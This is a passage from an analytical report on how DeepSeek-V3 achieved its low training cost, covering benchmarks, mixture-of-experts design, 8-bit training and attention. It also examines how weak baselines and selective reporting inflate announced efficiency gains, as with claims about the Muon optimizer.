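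| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 86.1 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |

V3 did best on problems with short, checkable answers, where it had learned from the earlier R1. It was weaker at recalling facts in English, which DeepSeek attributes to using more of the training tokens for Chinese knowledge. It also trailed Sonnet by almost nine points at repairing real software. That result, which comes from Amodei's competitor, fits his statement that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding.

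DeepSeek compared its model with the first version of GPT-4o, which was seven months old. It evidently had access to newer versions, because it used the August and November ones in a separate test of how well models judge answers. The choice probably made little difference to the quality comparison, since Epoch AI rates the August version only about a point above the first on its overall index. Age matters more for cost, because at the fourfold annual rate, seven months alone would more than halve the price of matching GPT-4o.

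That index is the best independent way of matching these models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which combines many benchmarks even when no two models have taken exactly the same ones. It assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer program then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, which in the original study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

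Epoch AI sets the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, a much later OpenAI model, scores 150. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* lists V3 at 132 and the October version of Sonnet at 133. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists Llama and the first GPT-4o at 128 and the June version of Sonnet at 130.

The rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured for the best models converts to about 13 points a year. At that rate, V3's 4-point lead over Llama and GPT-4o equals nearly four months of progress, and its 1-point deficit to the newer Sonnet equals about one month. Gaps of a point or two are probably too small to rank models reliably.

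Small changes in how a test is run can matter as much. On Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, DeepSeek reported 49.6% for V3 and 45.3% for Sonnet, while Epoch AI lists 48% for V3 and 52% for Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reported Sonnet six points ahead, while Epoch AI lists V3 two points ahead. DeepSeek's settings therefore didn't consistently favour its own model.

The index offers little support for Amodei's factor of 2. The Sonnet that Anthropic trained 9 to 12 months before his essay must have been the June version, and V3 scores slightly higher. If the two were equally good, training costs would normally fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, and V3 would be ahead of trend even if Sonnet had cost just $20 million.

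But a single number can hide a model's strengths on particular tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code. A company that wanted a programming assistant could reasonably have put V3 a factor of 2 or more behind Sonnet, while one that wanted help with mathematics would have put V3 ahead.

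In January 2025, Epoch AI compared V3's base model with what the leading American companies had released. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency, meaning how much quality a developer gets from a given amount of computing. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have trained a model as good as V3 with about half the compute. The estimate is hard to check because the compute behind the American models was secret. It is compatible with the 11-fold saving over Llama if Meta was even further behind than DeepSeek.

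## Where did the savings come from, and have others reproduced them?

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3, almost entirely because each token passes through 405 billion parameters in Llama and only 37 billion in V3. The token counts and the speeds per chip were nearly equal. Including attention, Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Llama and 250 billion for V3, a ratio of 9.8. By that count, V3's chips also ran about 12% faster than Llama's, which accounts for most of the remaining gap in GPU-hours.

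These numbers account for V3's low training cost but not its quality. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have cost about as much to train on the same tokens and would almost certainly have been much weaker. The gap counts as a saving only if something made up for the 368 billion active parameters V3 lacked. The candidates are its inactive parameters, its training methods and its data.

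### How V3 kept its chips busy

A mixture of experts is called a sparse model because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Sparse models need less arithmetic but tend to use chips less efficiently. DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on V2, its previous model, compares V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, with the company's earlier dense model of 67 billion. Training on a trillion tokens took 172,800 H800 GPU-hours for V2 and 300,600 for the dense model, a saving of 42.5%. V2 had 69% fewer active parameters, so much of the possible saving was lost. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the chips averaged 371 trillion FLOP per second on the dense model and only 203 trillion on V2.

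This claim is easier to assess than most because DeepSeek named the baseline and gave GPU-hours for both models on the same type of chip. But the 42.5% saving is per token. DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens and the older model on 2 trillion, so at the stated rates, pre-training took 1.4 million GPU-hours for V2 and 0.6 million for the older model. V2 was also the better model, and the 42.5% figure doesn't show how many GPU-hours the older design would have needed to match it.

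V3 has 76% more active parameters than V2 but took only 4% more GPU-hours per trillion tokens. If V3 had needed as many GPU-hours per active parameter and token as V2, its pre-training would have taken about 4.5 million GPU-hours, and Llama's run would have used 7 times as many GPU-hours as V3's instead of 11.6 times. DeepSeek mainly credits 8-bit arithmetic and a schedule that lets chips communicate while they compute. Some of the improvement may also come from V3's larger layers, which are easier to compute efficiently.

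An 8-bit number is very coarse. DeepSeek's format uses one bit for the sign, four for the size and three for the digits, so it can represent only the even numbers between 16 and 32. Before multiplying, a program rescales the values to fit the available range. If it uses one scale for a whole table, a single unusually large value pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers therefore used a separate scale for every 128 values in the data passing through the model, and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters. They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, they moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products.

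According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company compared this method with 16-bit training on two models, one with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion trained on 0.9 trillion. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Zhao and colleagues call this gap a loss of "accuracy", but it isn't a difference in benchmark scores. The larger test used about 3% of V3's compute, so it could have missed problems that appear only late in a long run. V3's own training went smoothly, which is reassuring, but there was no 16-bit V3 to compare it with.

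The method can fail if engineers simplify it. When DeepSeek's team applied the coarser 128-by-128 blocks to the error signals passed back through the layers, training of a 16-billion-parameter model failed after about 300 billion tokens.

Faster arithmetic made communication between chips a bigger problem, because chips that finish their calculations in half the time have half as long to exchange data before they run out of work. The H800's links to other chips in the same server carry only 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication across several chips and requires them to exchange data constantly.

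DeepSeek's engineers instead divided the layers into 16 groups on different chips and passed small batches of tokens from group to group. In a simple schedule, the chips holding the last group are idle until the first batch reaches them. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds in batches from both ends. It also pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can calculate for one while it sends data for the other.

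DeepSeek gives formulas for the waiting time under different schedules. Suppose a forward pass through one group takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass takes 2, half of it for calculating the changes to the parameters. With 16 groups, the usual schedule has 45 units of waiting, an improved one by other researchers has 15, and DualPipe has 14. The improved schedule had therefore already removed most of the waiting. DualPipe's main advantage is that it carries out communication during computation, which could otherwise have almost doubled the length of V3's run.

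### Why inactive parameters help

An expert adds no arithmetic for tokens the router doesn't send it, but it can learn from the tokens it receives. A sparse model can therefore store more than a dense model that needs the same arithmetic.

DeepSeek's version is fine-grained, with many small experts instead of a few large ones. V3 picks 8 of 256. If DeepSeek had merged every four experts into one, V3 could have picked 2 of 64 with the same amount of arithmetic, but the number of possible combinations would have dropped from about 410 trillion to 2,016. The shared expert learns common patterns so that the others don't all have to.

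DeepSeek's early evidence for this design was a small model with 16 billion parameters, about 2.8 billion of them active. It performed as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data. That is a 2.5-fold saving in training compute, far less than 11-fold.

The Chinese company Ant Group reported larger savings in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and measured the compute multiplier of sparse designs over dense ones at equal training loss. The multiplier grew as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget rose. The researchers then tested their results on two models trained on the same trillion tokens. A sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion while using over 7 times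 less compute. Its average benchmark score was slightly higher (45.5 against 44.0), but it did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

Their formula for the multiplier is approximately

compute multiplier = (A + 0.016)^−k

where A is the share of experts that each token uses. The exponent k increases with the compute budget and also depends on the size of the experts. For the 17.5-billion-parameter model, A is 3.4% and k is about 0.65, which gives a multiplier of 7. V3 uses 9 of 257 experts per token, or 3.5%, and its much larger budget raises k to about 0.80. The multiplier is then about 11, almost exactly the gap with Llama. (The paper leaves the bases of its logarithms open. This calculation uses base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduce the sevenfold result.)

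The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence. Ant Group checked the formula at only about a hundredth of V3's compute budget, and Llama and V3 were trained on different data. Tian and colleagues count FLOP rather than time, so their multiplier excludes slowdowns like the one DeepSeek had with V2.

Researchers have disagreed about whether sparse models' advantage lasts at large scale. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues think the earlier study found this because it gave every model the same amount of data. For a given compute budget, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense one, so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained. In their own tests, Tian and colleagues adjusted the amount of data to the model and tuned the training settings for each budget.

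*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) tested another objection, that sparse models get their advantage by taking up far more memory. It compared sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. The researchers trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion, and tuned the shape of the dense baselines. Sparse models still won when about 20% of their parameters were active. They needed less arithmetic per token, so they could process more tokens for the same compute. They kept their lead when the researchers repeated data instead of adding new text.

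This is strong evidence for sparse models in general, but it doesn't support V3's specific settings. V3 activates only 5.5% of its parameters, well below the share that Li and colleagues found to work best. DeepSeek accepted a model that needs a lot of memory in order to reduce computation, while Li and colleagues held memory fixed.

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers tested the number and type of experts separately. They report that in a model of about 20 billion parameters, 256 experts gave a clearly lower training loss than 64 or 128 for the same amount of computation, while 512 were hardly better. Adding a shared expert also helped slightly. Another company's tests therefore support DeepSeek's choice of 256 small experts and one shared expert, at least for small models.

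### Load balancing and multi-token prediction

Two further changes were meant to make V3 better without adding much to its cost. One concerns the router. If it sends most tokens to a few popular experts, the chips that hold the others have little to do. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the choice directly:

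chosen experts = the 8 with the highest s + b

Here, s measures how well an expert fits the token, and b is a correction for that expert. After each training step, the program lowers b by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones. V3 kept only a very weak penalty to prevent extreme cases.

The other change is multi-token prediction. An extra layer at the end of the model predicts the token after the next one, and training reduces both errors together:

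total loss = loss on the next token + λ × loss on the token after it

DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and to 0.1 after that. The idea is that the model then learns more from each piece of text. Developers can drop the extra layer after training, or use it to speed up text generation.

DeepSeek tested each change at two sizes. These are the results for the larger models, which had about 229 billion parameters and used roughly 2% of V3's compute:

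| Benchmark | Without multi-token prediction | With it | Balancing by penalty | Balancing by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 70.0 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 46.3 |

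Multi-token prediction barely improved the prediction of ordinary text, and both changes lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The largest gains are on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so a gain of 9.2 points means 15 more problems solved. DeepSeek reports a single score per model and no margins of error. The tests of multi-token prediction also used equal data rather than equal compute, although the extra layer adds some computation. Both changes probably helped V3 a little, mostly in programming and mathematics, but nothing in the table suggests that either could account for a large part of an 11-fold saving.

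DeepSeek's follow-up test also makes the balancing method look less special. In models with 1 billion parameters, the usual penalty, applied to each text separately, gave a loss of 2.258. DeepSeek's correction gave 2.253, but so did a penalty applied to a whole batch of texts. The benefit seems to come from allowing uneven use within a single text, which a conventional penalty can also do.

That improvement is 0.22%. In its tests of 8-bit training, DeepSeek treated a difference of up to 0.25% as normal randomness. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one is a final result and the other a limit on a fluctuating curve. Still, if 0.25% is noise, a single test can't establish a gain of 0.22%. DeepSeek has somewhat stronger evidence than a single test, because it found almost the same difference in models of 3 billion parameters.

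### Latent attention saves memory

Multi-head latent attention mainly reduces the memory V3 needs when generating text, though it is often listed among the reasons for the model's low training cost. When a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3's attention has 128 parallel parts, or heads, in each layer. Ordinary attention with that many heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them to 576 and reconstructs what it needs.

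Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For an input of 128,000 tokens, that is 9 gigabytes instead of 66. Storing less makes V3 cheaper to serve and helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers. It does little for pre-training, where the model reads whole texts at once and doesn't need the stored data. Attention takes up 11% of V3's training arithmetic and less than 1% of Llama's, so counting it slightly narrows the gap between the two models' totals.

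Outside tests suggest that latent attention roughly matches its rivals in quality, though it can require changes to the training method. The usual alternative is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Z.ai's engineers tried both for the model described in *GLM-5* (2026). When they trained with Muon, a newer method for calculating parameter updates, latent attention did worse at first, scoring 33.5 on HumanEval against 38.5 for grouped-query attention. After they adapted Muon to treat each head separately, latent attention scored 36.7. They then considered the two equal, although latent attention was still slightly behind on three of the four benchmarks (RACE, BBH, GSM8K and HumanEval).

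In a much smaller test, on a model of about 54 million parameters, *Muon* (2025) reports almost the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for latent attention (8.46) and standard attention (8.43). Combining latent attention with a mixture of experts lowered perplexity to 7.25, which again suggests that the mixture of experts matters more.

The gains in generation speed are moderate and depend on the chip. *MLAfication* (2026) found that, at 16-bit precision, models converted to latent attention generated text 1.03 to 1.55 times as fast as the grouped-query originals. But in *GQLA* (2026), a converted model with 671 billion parameters ran 22% to 35% faster on Nvidia's H20 chips when it switched to a grouped-query form. Z.ai's engineers say DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, which likely explains the difference. The engineers cut the number by a third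 for their own model.

Multi-token prediction also makes text generation 1.8 times as fast, according to Zhao and colleagues, because V3's extra layer guesses the second token correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Faster generation doesn't reduce the $5.576 million training cost, but it would lower the price customers pay.

### Other companies' versions of V3

DeepSeek made replication easier by releasing three important pieces of its software: DeepGEMM for 8-bit multiplication, DeepEP for communication between experts, and DualPipe, but anyone who wants to train a model like V3 still has to build the rest of the software.

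Huawei has arrived at a design close to V3's on different hardware. Its Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, 61 layers and 256 experts per sparse layer, along with latent attention and multi-token prediction. Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs for the company's Ascend chips and chose one almost identical in shape to V3 but slightly wider. The eight best designs in the simulation all had experts as wide as DeepSeek's and latent attention with the same number of heads. The engineers had aimed for about 700 billion parameters from the start, so the search doesn't explain the similar size.

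Huawei trained its model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached a utilisation of 30.0%, up from 18.9% before it improved communication and memory use. This is good independent evidence that a large sparse model wastes much of a cluster's speed unless engineers work hard to prevent it. A GPU-hour figure also means little on other hardware. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken it 117 days, or 17 million chip-hours, whereas DeepSeek reported 2.664 million on H800s. Huawei calls its model comparable to R1, which supports the claim that the design works, but its run can neither confirm nor refute DeepSeek's cost.

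Z.ai used DeepSeek's design at a larger scale in GLM-5. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice V3's total. Z.ai reports results on par with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, leading American models of late 2025. A competitor is unlikely to commit that much compute to a design it doesn't expect to work well. But GLM-5 also used newer methods and different data, so its results can't show how much compute DeepSeek's techniques saved.

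### The run nobody can repeat

Nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun V3's pre-training, because the company has not released the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. DeepSeek describes the data only briefly, saying that they contain a larger share of mathematics and programming than V2's data and more languages besides English and Chinese, and that it improved its methods for removing repeated material.

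The missing data matters because better text can produce a better model from the same number of GPU-hours. DeepSeek attributes V3's lead over V2 to a better architecture, a larger model, more tokens and higher data quality, without estimating how much each contributed. The same uncertainty affects the comparison with Llama, because V3 leads by a wide margin in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek had devoted more of its training data to those subjects.

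Another team could train V3's published design on public text. That would be a good test of the reported GPU-hours, but if the new model were weaker than V3, nobody could tell whether the data was worse or DeepSeek had left something out of its account of the method. To measure what the sparse design contributed, someone would have to train a dense model on the same data as V3. Training one the size of Llama would cost about $60 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Training one with 37 billion parameters would cost only about as much as V3 and would show how much V3's 634 billion inactive parameters add. Both comparisons would require DeepSeek's data.

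The independent studies have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues released all their trained models but used an internal dataset, and Ant Group's researchers used a corpus their own team had built.

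## How far does selective reporting distort announced gains?

Even if outsiders could rerun every test a developer publishes, the announced gains could be too large on average. The developer decides what to compare its method with, which experiments to report and whether to publish at all, and these choices can inflate the gains even when every reported number is accurate.

### Weak baselines, lucky winners and silence

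A new method looks better when its inventors compare it with a badly configured old one. One of the most important settings in a training run is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters shift after each batch. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to a model with 100 million parameters and changed only the learning rate. Training became up to twice as fast. At least five papers on new training methods had used that recipe as their baseline, so a method that beat it by a factor of 2 may have been no better than the old method with a good learning rate. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because researchers tend to tune their own method for weeks and copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper.

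Chance also favours a developer that runs many experiments. Suppose a company tests 20 changes to its training method, none of which has any true effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 5%, meaning that random error typically moves the result by about that much. On average, the best of the 20 will seem to save about 9%:

expected best result = 5% × 1.87 ≈ 9.3%

The 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With 5 useless changes, the best result averages 5.8%, and with 100 it averages 12.5%. In 37% of batches of 20 useless changes, at least one beats the baseline by two standard errors or more, which many researchers would take as a real effect. If the company measured the winner again, its gain would average zero.

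Selection exaggerates real improvements too. If the true effects of the 20 changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, the best measured saving averages about 13%, but the true saving from that change averages only half as much.

An error of 5% is realistic for language models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that training loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly as

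loss ∝ compute^−0.05

A 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in estimated compute. At that ratio, the 0.25% difference that DeepSeek treated as normal randomness in its 8-bit tests corresponds to 5% of compute. The 0.22% gain from its load-balancing method would correspond to about 4%, which is less than the average apparent gain from picking the best of five changes that have no real effect.

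Luck of this kind can't produce an 11-fold saving, but its effects can compound. If a developer tested 20 useless changes, kept the one that appeared best, and repeated this ten times, multiplying the ten apparent gains would give a compute multiplier of 2.4. One direct comparison between the finished recipe and the original would reveal the error.

A developer can choose not to publish an unimpressive training cost. If five companies' training runs cost 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2.5 times what the industry's trend predicts, the median company is exactly on trend. But if only the first company publishes its cost, the public sees a model 2.5 times cheaper than expected and may conclude that the whole industry has sped up. Companies can also withhold the baseline for a comparison, as Amodei did when he compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet without giving Sonnet's exact cost.

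### Moonshot's claim about Muon

In February 2025, Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, made an efficiency claim that outsiders could test. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reported that Muon needs about 52% of the training FLOP that AdamW, the standard method, needs to reach the same loss.

Muon and AdamW are optimizers, the rules by which the training program turns error signals into changes to the parameters. AdamW handles each parameter separately and scales its change by the typical size of that parameter's recent error signals. Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once. Mathematically, any table of proposed changes equals a product UΣVᵀ, in which U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon drops the strengths:

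UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

The model then learns equally in all these directions instead of mostly in a few dominant ones. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so the program approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Other researchers had introduced Muon in 2024 for small models. Moonshot's team added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and rescaled Muon's updates to about the same size as AdamW's.

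The team compared AdamW and Muon on dense models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 9 billion to 39 billion tokens. They searched systematically for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon. This was a more serious baseline than an old recipe copied from another paper, and the shared settings should, if anything, have favoured AdamW.

A larger experiment shows how much a good control matters. Moonshot trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, once with Muon and once with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 60.4 on MMLU and the AdamW version scored 60.2. DeepSeek's small model of nearly the same design had scored 53.3 after 1.33 trillion tokens. Without the AdamW version, a reader might have credited Muon with the seven-point lead over DeepSeek's model, nearly all of which came from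 something else, such as better data. Muon had clearer leads over AdamW in programming (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and mathematics (19.8 against 16.1 on MATH), but it did worse on the reasoning test BBH (43.2 against 45.3).

Moonshot's own results also suggest that the advantage shrinks with scale. The team fitted these curves, in which C is the training compute:

Muon: loss = 2.506 × C^−0.052

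AdamW: loss = 2.608 × C^−0.054

Muon's curve starts lower but falls more slowly. Extended to the compute of V3's pre-training, the curves imply that Muon would need about 70% of AdamW's FLOP instead of half. That is a very rough figure, since rounding in the two exponents alone allows anything from about 57% to 85%, and the extrapolation covers a factor of nearly 10,000. (The calculation assumes that C counts days of computing at 10^15 FLOP per second, a common unit that gives realistic losses.)

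### Tests against tuned baselines

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of text, from about 20 tokens per parameter, a widely used estimate of the best amount for a fixed compute budget, to eight times that. For each optimizer they changed one setting at a time, kept every change that clearly helped and continued until nothing did. This was too expensive for the largest models, so they predicted those settings from the smaller ones. They then calculated

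speed-up = tokens AdamW needs for a given loss ÷ tokens the other optimizer needs

No optimizer achieved a speed-up above 1.4 times. Muon's speed-up was between 1.3 and 1.4 times on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the longest Muon run averaged 66.98% over ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the AdamW run, so Muon's lower loss had no visible benefit. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

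Wen and colleagues also list ten earlier claims about new optimizers. Eight were for a 2× speed-up and one was for 3×. The tenth was for a 1.4× speed-up from an optimizer called Soap, whose inventors had tuned their baseline separately. That claim was the closest to the new test results.

An untuned baseline can't fully explain Moonshot's factor of 2, because Moonshot had tuned AdamW. However, Moonshot used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for its model with 545 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million. Learning rates don't carry over exactly between set-ups, but a gap of at least fourfold suggests that Moonshot's search may have missed better AdamW settings. Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing models before training ends, while the learning rate is still high, because the ranking of optimizers can still change. They name Moonshot's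 paper as an example, and its comparison at 1.2 trillion tokens came early in a planned run of 5.7 trillion.

In a second benchmark published the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. On their smallest models, with small batches, Moonshot's version of Muon was the best optimizer in the shortest runs, but its lead over AdamW shrank in longer runs. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, which both build on AdamW, performed best.

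The two benchmarks produced different rankings, with Wen and colleagues finding Muon clearly ahead of MARS. They attribute the difference mostly to batch size. Muon does better with large batches, and Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most heavily tuned tests by Semenov and colleagues used about 20,000 to 100,000. Even carefully tuned comparisons can therefore produce different rankings, and a developer can still choose the conditions that suit its method.

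Qiu and colleagues replied to these results in December 2025, arguing that poor settings can also hurt the new method. Tuning every large model is too expensive, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to scale up its settings, but a rule that works for AdamW may not suit Muon. Muon's speed-up stayed close to 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rule adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the model's width, but it fell below 1.1 at the largest size under a rule that works well for AdamW. Some of the decline in the earlier benchmark may therefore come from Muon's settings rather than from Muon itself.

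Some of the critics then found a way to preserve more of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, a technique that holds constant the overall magnitude of each weight matrix and of each update to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon alone still gained about 10% over AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20% to 30%, and more in longer runs.

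| Test | Parameters | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2025 | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, September 2025 | 0.1 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| The same | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, December 2025 | 0.2 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, June 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 1.1, or 1.2 to 1.3 with Hyperball |

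*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens, a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2, which is consistent with the lower results. By contrast, *Muon* reports that the optimizer needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, in line with Moonshot, but its tests also used Moonshot's scaling to transfer settings between the optimizers. The most carefully tuned tests suggest a real compute saving of about 10% to 30%, well short of half. Even so, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives a factor of about 2 and stresses that this is "not a marginal improvement".

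### Tokens, time and larger models

All these speed-ups count tokens or FLOP, so they leave out the extra time that Muon's own calculations take. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two very small language models, of 18 million and 34 million parameters, with 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. Muon's average loss over the run was 3% to 4% lower for the same amount of data, but AdamW's was 3% to 7% lower for the same amount of time, because the optimizer took up more than half of Muon's training time and less than a tenth of AdamW's. A company could therefore truthfully claim an advantage for either optimizer by choosing which comparison to report.

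Akhtar and colleagues caution against applying their timings to larger models, and NVIDIA's measurements support that warning. On Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, each chip performed 1,051 trillion FLOP per second of model arithmetic with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon. Because the difference is only 2%, a reduction in tokens would reduce GPU-hours by nearly the same proportion.

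The largest published comparison also comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter one on 1 trillion. They conclude that Muon matches or beats AdamW, most clearly with very large batches, but their benchmark scores are more mixed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon raised the programming average from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8. The Muon run also used batches twice as large, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference between the two runs. Large batches mainly let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, which doesn't necessarily reduce GPU-hours. Their largest runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of V3's compute.

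Adoption provides some evidence at larger scale. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but used Muon for most of the parameters in *DeepSeek-V4*, and Z.ai and Moonshot have also trained models with Muon or a variant. These companies pay for their own compute, so they presumably found some advantage in private tests. Their choice shows little about how large that advantage is, since even a 10% saving on a large run would justify the switch.

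### Announcements after V3

Outsiders could dispute Moonshot's claim because its paper named the baseline, the models and the settings. Many announcements since V3 have given much less.

In February 2025, OpenAI said in its safety documentation for GPT-4.5 that the model was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4. In June, MiniMax reported in a paper that the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model M1 cost $534,700. Alibaba announced in September that the base model of Qwen3-Next had matched the older Qwen3-32B with less than 10% of the GPU-hours. In November, CNBC cited an unnamed source who said Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, and Moonshot's staff replied that this was not an official number.

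DeepSeek's more recent announcements emphasise the cost of using its models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that is more capable and cheaper to deploy. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, also led with the price for customers.

The table lists what each source provides alongside its efficiency claim:

| Model | Claim | GPU-hours | Tokens | Baseline | Exclusions |
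|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Over 10 times the computational efficiency | No | No | GPT-4, without figures | No |
| M1 | $534,700 for reinforcement learning | Yes, as 512 H800s for three weeks | No | None for the cost | Only by naming the stage |
| Qwen3-Next | Under 10% of the training cost | Only as a ratio | 15 trillion | Qwen3-32B | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million (press) | No | No | No | No |
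| *DeepSeek-V4* | Efficient handling of very long inputs | No | 32 trillion (Flash), 33 trillion (Pro) | None for training cost | No training cost given |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Lower deployment cost | No | No | None for training cost | No training cost given |

OpenAI's claim is the hardest to test. "Computational efficiency" could refer to training or to use, and OpenAI did not disclose the compute for either model or a way to adjust for their difference in quality.

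Alibaba clearly named Qwen3-32B as the baseline for Qwen3-Next's tenfold training saving, but this choice makes the saving look large. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, over 1,000 per parameter, and Qwen3-Next on only 15 trillion. The shorter training accounts for a factor of 2.4, which leaves a little over 4 for the new design. A dense model the size of Qwen3-32B trained on 15 trillion tokens would have been a fairer baseline, since the last 21 trillion tokens probably improved Qwen3-32B only slightly.

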